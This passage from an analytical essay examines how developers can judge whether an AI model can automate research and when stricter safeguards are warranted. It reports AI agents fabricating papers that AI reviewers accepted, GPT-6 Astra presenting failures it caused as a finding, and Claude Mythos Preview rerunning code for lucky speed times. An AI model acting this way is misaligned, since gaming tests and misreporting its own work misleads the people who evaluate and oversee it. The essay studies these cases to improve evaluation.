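Even a full set of tests would not always yield one percentage for the AI system's share. In an invented example, a strong model solves a problem 80% of the time with an expert's hint and 20% without it, while a weak model solves it 5% of the time with the hint and never without it. The hint adds 60 percentage points to the strong model's success rate but only 5 to the weak model's. Averaging the two, as the Shapley value in game theory does, credits the hint with 32.5 of the 80 points and the stronger model with 47.5. Someone who plans to use the strong model without an expert needs only the 20% figure.

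## Can these indicators guide decisions about AI systems?

A developer that has just trained a model must decide within weeks whether to release it and whether to let it work on the company's own research. It therefore needs a forecast of what the model can do, and it has to weigh the risk of using unnecessary safeguards against the risk of leaving off necessary ones. Suppose the harm from leaving stricter safeguards off a model that can automate AI research is 20 times the burden of using them. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model has this ability is above 5%.

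Announced successes can only raise that chance, because the announcements leave out the failures. Results on problems chosen in advance can also lower it. Suppose the chance starts at 20%, and a model with the ability would solve at least five of the problems 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a model without it. If the model solves fewer than five, the odds formula puts the chance below 3%, and the developer can reasonably skip the stricter safeguards. This holds only if the testers ran the model under good conditions, since a small budget or poor software could make a capable model fail too.

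### Uptake arrives after the decision

Independent uptake is the best outcome evidence that a contribution is significant, but models change faster than researchers publish. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores on a test that Epoch AI published in late October 2026. By mid-November, Epoch had results for their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If a mathematician built on one of GPT-6 Astra's proofs in October and published the work the next spring, the paper would be evidence about a model that few people still used.

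Such evidence is still useful for judging the model's successors. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model applies only to that model on that date, whereas later models add to a measured capability. If outsiders have reused an older model's results, its successor can probably produce results at least as useful. But a lack of reuse doesn't show the most that the successor could do, which a developer needs to know before leaving safeguards off.

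Blind replication is faster. A developer could give an outside team 20 claimed improvements, half from the AI system and half from its own researchers, without revealing which are which. The team would rerun each one and report which worked. This could take only weeks, and it tests correctness without bias for or against AI. It provides little evidence about whether anyone wants the improvements.

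Accepted code changes are better evidence of that. The maintainers of a software project often decide within days whether to accept a change, and they have to maintain what they accept, as LLVM's maintainers did when they took AlphaDev's sorting routines. Because a raw count would reward a model for submitting many trivial fixes, an evaluator could count only changes that solve a problem the maintainers had already listed, then check how many are still in use after 90 days. The maintainers should not work for the model's developer.

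### Solving problems and finding them

FrontierMath Erdős and similar tests measure whether a model can solve a problem that someone else has stated. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover what a crucial lemma should state than to prove it. Litt sees his research mainly as a search for the simplest cases that mathematicians do not yet understand. A model could resolve every conjecture on Bloom's list without doing such a search.

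The two abilities overlap, because solving a hard problem usually requires inventing smaller ones. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, leaving every mathematical choice to the model. As Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, the model did not prove the hypothesis. It generated more than 600 ideas and eventually proved that over 66% of the zeros covered by the hypothesis lie on the line where all of them would lie if the hypothesis were true. The previous best figure was about 42%. The model had found a part of the problem that it could solve, but number theorists had been trying to raise this percentage for decades, so the model did not have to discover that the question was worth asking.

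Gusev and Bernal Neira gave agents more freedom in their own experiment, setting a scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, but supplying no scientific ideas. They have found no major scientific error in the part of the output they have checked. But this shows only that agents can choose questions they are able to answer. Whether those questions were good depends on what other researchers do with the answers.

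Epoch AI tested a broader range of work by giving models tasks that its own employees do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace, one attempt and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

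The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into informative experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Nothing in the experiment warned Astra that its own settings had caused the failures, whereas a mathematician who submits a flawed proof to the proof checker Lean gets an error message.

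*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie for the lead on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Benchmark scores therefore didn't reflect a large difference in how well the models do this kind of work. A model's strength on benchmarks in one field also may not carry over to another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A developer worried about AI automating AI research should probably give the software score more weight.

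A finding that no task was passed is less reassuring than it sounds, because a pass rate can stay near zero for a long time and then rise very quickly, giving little early warning. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time. It will meet all 20 only 2% of the time, but this rises to 36% if it meets each criterion 95% of the time, and to 82% at 99%. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

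How much the coverage problem matters depends on the decision. Entry-level researchers usually work on questions that a senior colleague has chosen, so a model could replace many of these researchers without being good at choosing questions. A company that wants to know whether AI could run its whole research programme also needs to test how well the model chooses questions. The company could have the model and several researchers each propose ten questions, seal the lists, and check a year later which questions people had found worth pursuing.

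### What happens when developers know what counts

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target. Solved open problems were decent evidence of research ability when mathematicians solved them for their own reasons, but they are worse evidence if a regulator or investors reward the number solved.

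A developer can increase its count of solved problems without improving its model. If the model solves 2% of the problems on a long list, trying 50 will produce about one success and trying 5,000 will produce about 100. The developer can also look for easy problems. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website popularised them, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

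Developers can also arrange uptake by funding follow-up papers or giving researchers free access to a model in return for trying its results. In the earlier invented example, independent reuse within a year had a likelihood ratio of 10 (50% ÷ 5%). If a developer pays for follow-up work on nearly everything it announces, those percentages might rise to 95% and 80%, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by counting only users who paid their own costs and giving most weight to adoption by competitors, who would prefer not to help the developer.

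Acceptance by reviewers is especially easy to game when the reviewers are AI systems too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, describe an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had carried out. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Even if the most lenient reviewer accepted every sound paper, it would be only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a sound paper as a fabricated one. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. Other researchers changed AI reviewers' scores by rewriting a paper's rhetoric without altering its content.

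Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how such habits could become entrenched. Some authors write mainly to get accepted while others explore, and some reviewers rely on superficial signs of quality while others check carefully. If *x* is the share of authors who write for acceptance and *y* is the share of reviews that are superficial, then:

**advantage of writing for acceptance = α + βy**

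**advantage of superficial reviewing = γ + κx**

Here α and γ are negative, because honest work is more rewarding when nearly everyone does it. β and κ are positive, because each bad habit makes the other more rewarding. Suppose α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 5. Writing for acceptance is then more rewarding than honest work once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and superficial reviewing is more rewarding than careful reviewing once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. If both shares are at 80%, a reform that cuts superficial reviews to 50% will fail, because both shares will still be above their thresholds and will rise again. A reform that cuts superficial reviews to 10% could succeed if it lasts long enough for authors to change their habits.

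Liu and colleagues chose their numerical inputs for illustration and do not forecast what will happen to any real conference. Their model still suggests that occasional spot checks by a regulator may achieve nothing if they are too rare to change incentives. Careful audits work in the model by making α or γ more negative. An audit of AI developers could have an outsider pick announced results at random, examine the logs and publish the findings.

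### When everybody has the same model

Failures by people who lacked a new model are poor evidence about what people can do with it. A developer's lead may keep such failures informative for only a short time. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download score about as well as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. If research ability spreads at the same speed, an evaluator in December should largely ignore human failures from before the summer when judging a problem's current difficulty.

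Good open problems are also running out. Bloom's list lost a quarter of its 68 conjectures in about two months. If it kept losing a quarter of what remained every two months, about 12 would be left after a year. The real rate could be slower, because the hardest ones remain, or faster, because models are improving.

An evaluator can partly solve both problems by using earlier models' failures as the new baseline, such as GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts at 56 of Bloom's conjectures. If every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, the formula for failed attempts gives the next one a 1 in 174 chance. An equally capable model that tried each conjecture once would solve about 0.3 of them on average. A successor that solved five at a similar cost would be better at this kind of problem than Astra, regardless of what mathematicians can now do with the same tools. The evaluator would first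 have to exclude any conjecture whose solution was published before the successor's training ended.

Solved problems also lead to new ones. After mathematicians disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, Bloom included the version for whole numbers in his list. But new questions have no history of failed attempts, so evaluators have to rely more on experts to judge which are hard.

### What would count in AI research itself?

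Training models faster is an obvious goal for AI research, and progress on it is publicly recorded. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to the same level of accuracy on the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips, as quickly as possible. Between 2024 and late 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Anyone can rerun the winning code.

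Speed records need careful measurement, though, because a model can rerun the same code until it gets a lucky time, as Claude Mythos Preview did. If random variation changes a program's running time by about 1%, the best of 160 runs will look about 2.7% faster than the average, even if the code is unchanged. Test organisers should therefore time the submitted code over a fixed number of new runs.

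A component can also become much faster with little effect on the whole. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation must have taken only about 5% of the training time. The saving is valuable to Google, but far from the doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic uses as a threshold.

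Adoption by a rival laboratory would be stronger evidence of a genuine contribution than use by the inventor's own company. Keller Jordan and his collaborators developed a training method called Muon during the NanoGPT contest, and the Chinese company Moonshot used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. Moonshot risked an expensive training run on an idea from people it had no connection with. People invented Muon, but an AI system's improvement could spread in the same way. However, the leading companies keep most of their training methods secret. Outsiders may never learn that a competitor has adopted an idea, so a lack of known adoption is very weak evidence against it.

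Kimi K2's training also overcame a long-standing engineering problem. Large training runs have often suffered from loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error that can waste days of computing. Google's team hit about 20 of them while training PaLM in 2022, and got past each one by going back to an earlier point in training and skipping some of the data. Moonshot reported none in the whole of Kimi K2's training. If an AI system fixed a problem with this kind of documented history, the earlier workarounds would show that competent engineers had wanted a solution and lacked one.

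Epoch AI has begun using an evaluation called InnovationEval to test whether AI can do such work. Owen's early answer, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), is no. A developer could add evidence that outsiders don't have, such as which faults took its engineers the most time last year and how many of those faults its new model can fix.

### A test with fixed dates

The pieces above can be combined into one procedure. In a hypothetical example, a developer will finish a model on 1 March and must decide by 1 April whether it needs stricter safeguards.

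| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | An outside organiser fixes 60 unsolved problems from AI research, in 12 groups of five related problems, and runs the previous model on them. The developer commits to stricter safeguards if at least five of the new model's results survive every check. |
| 1 March | The new model gets three attempts at each problem, with a fixed budget. The organiser logs all 180. |
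| 15 March | Specialists search papers and code for earlier solutions, and check the logs for human help. |
| 25 March | Experts rate the significance of the remaining results, mixed with unlabelled results by human researchers. |
| 1 April | The developer applies its rule. |
| 1 July, and yearly from the next April | The organiser counts independent uptake of every result, including those the experts rated poorly. |

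Suppose the new model produces 15 results that work. The specialists find four of them in earlier sources, and the experts rate six of the other 11 as at least as significant as the typical human result. The success rate is 10%, compared with the 25% the developer might have announced in March. The previous model produced only one result that passed every check. By the figures at the start of this section, the chance that the new model can automate AI research rises from 20% to 69%, so the developer applies the stricter safeguards.

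Those six results may be worth less than six independent successes. Bloom concedes that one new insight might conceivably solve all seven Sidon-set problems in FrontierMath Erdős. A model that did this and nothing else would score 7 out of 68, or 10%. Counted as one success among 62 separate subjects, the score would be under 2%. Statisticians correct for such overlap with this formula, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group:

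**effective number of problems = number of problems ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 60 problems provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate widens from roughly 4–21% to 1–32%. The decision would stay the same. Even if a model without the ability had a 25% chance, rather than 10%, of reaching five results through one lucky insight, the chance that the new model has the ability would still be 47%, far above the 5% at which the safeguards are worth having.

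Several indicators attached to one result can overlap in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 100 announced results are genuine. Twelve of the 20 genuine results and 12 of the other 80 answer a question on a list of open problems, so this indicator has a likelihood ratio of 60% ÷ 15% = 4. Reports of earlier failed attempts also exist for 60% of the genuine results and 15% of the others, which gives the same ratio. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, which would make a result with both indicators 80% likely to be genuine if the indicators did not overlap.

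But many of the reports come from people who simply repeat what the list implies. Of the 12 genuine results on the list, ten also come with a report of failures, and so do nine of the 12 others. Only ten of the 19 results with both indicators are genuine, or 53%. The list alone already gave 50%. The correct calculation uses the second indicator's ratio among results that have the first:

**combined ratio = ratio for the list × (chance of a report if listed and genuine ÷ chance of a report if listed and not genuine)**

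This gives 4 × (10/12 ÷ 9/12), or about 4.4 instead of 16. An evaluator who doesn't know how much two indicators overlap can use the stronger one alone, which will usually be more accurate than multiplying the two.

The uptake counts come too late for the decision in April, but the organiser can use them to assess the faster checks. If outsiders reuse four of the six results that the experts rated highly and none of the other five, the ratings deserve more weight next time. If they reuse both groups at the same rate, the developer should rely less on the experts when it finishes its next model. One round would be too small to settle this, but after five or six the organiser could replace guessed likelihood ratios with measured ones.
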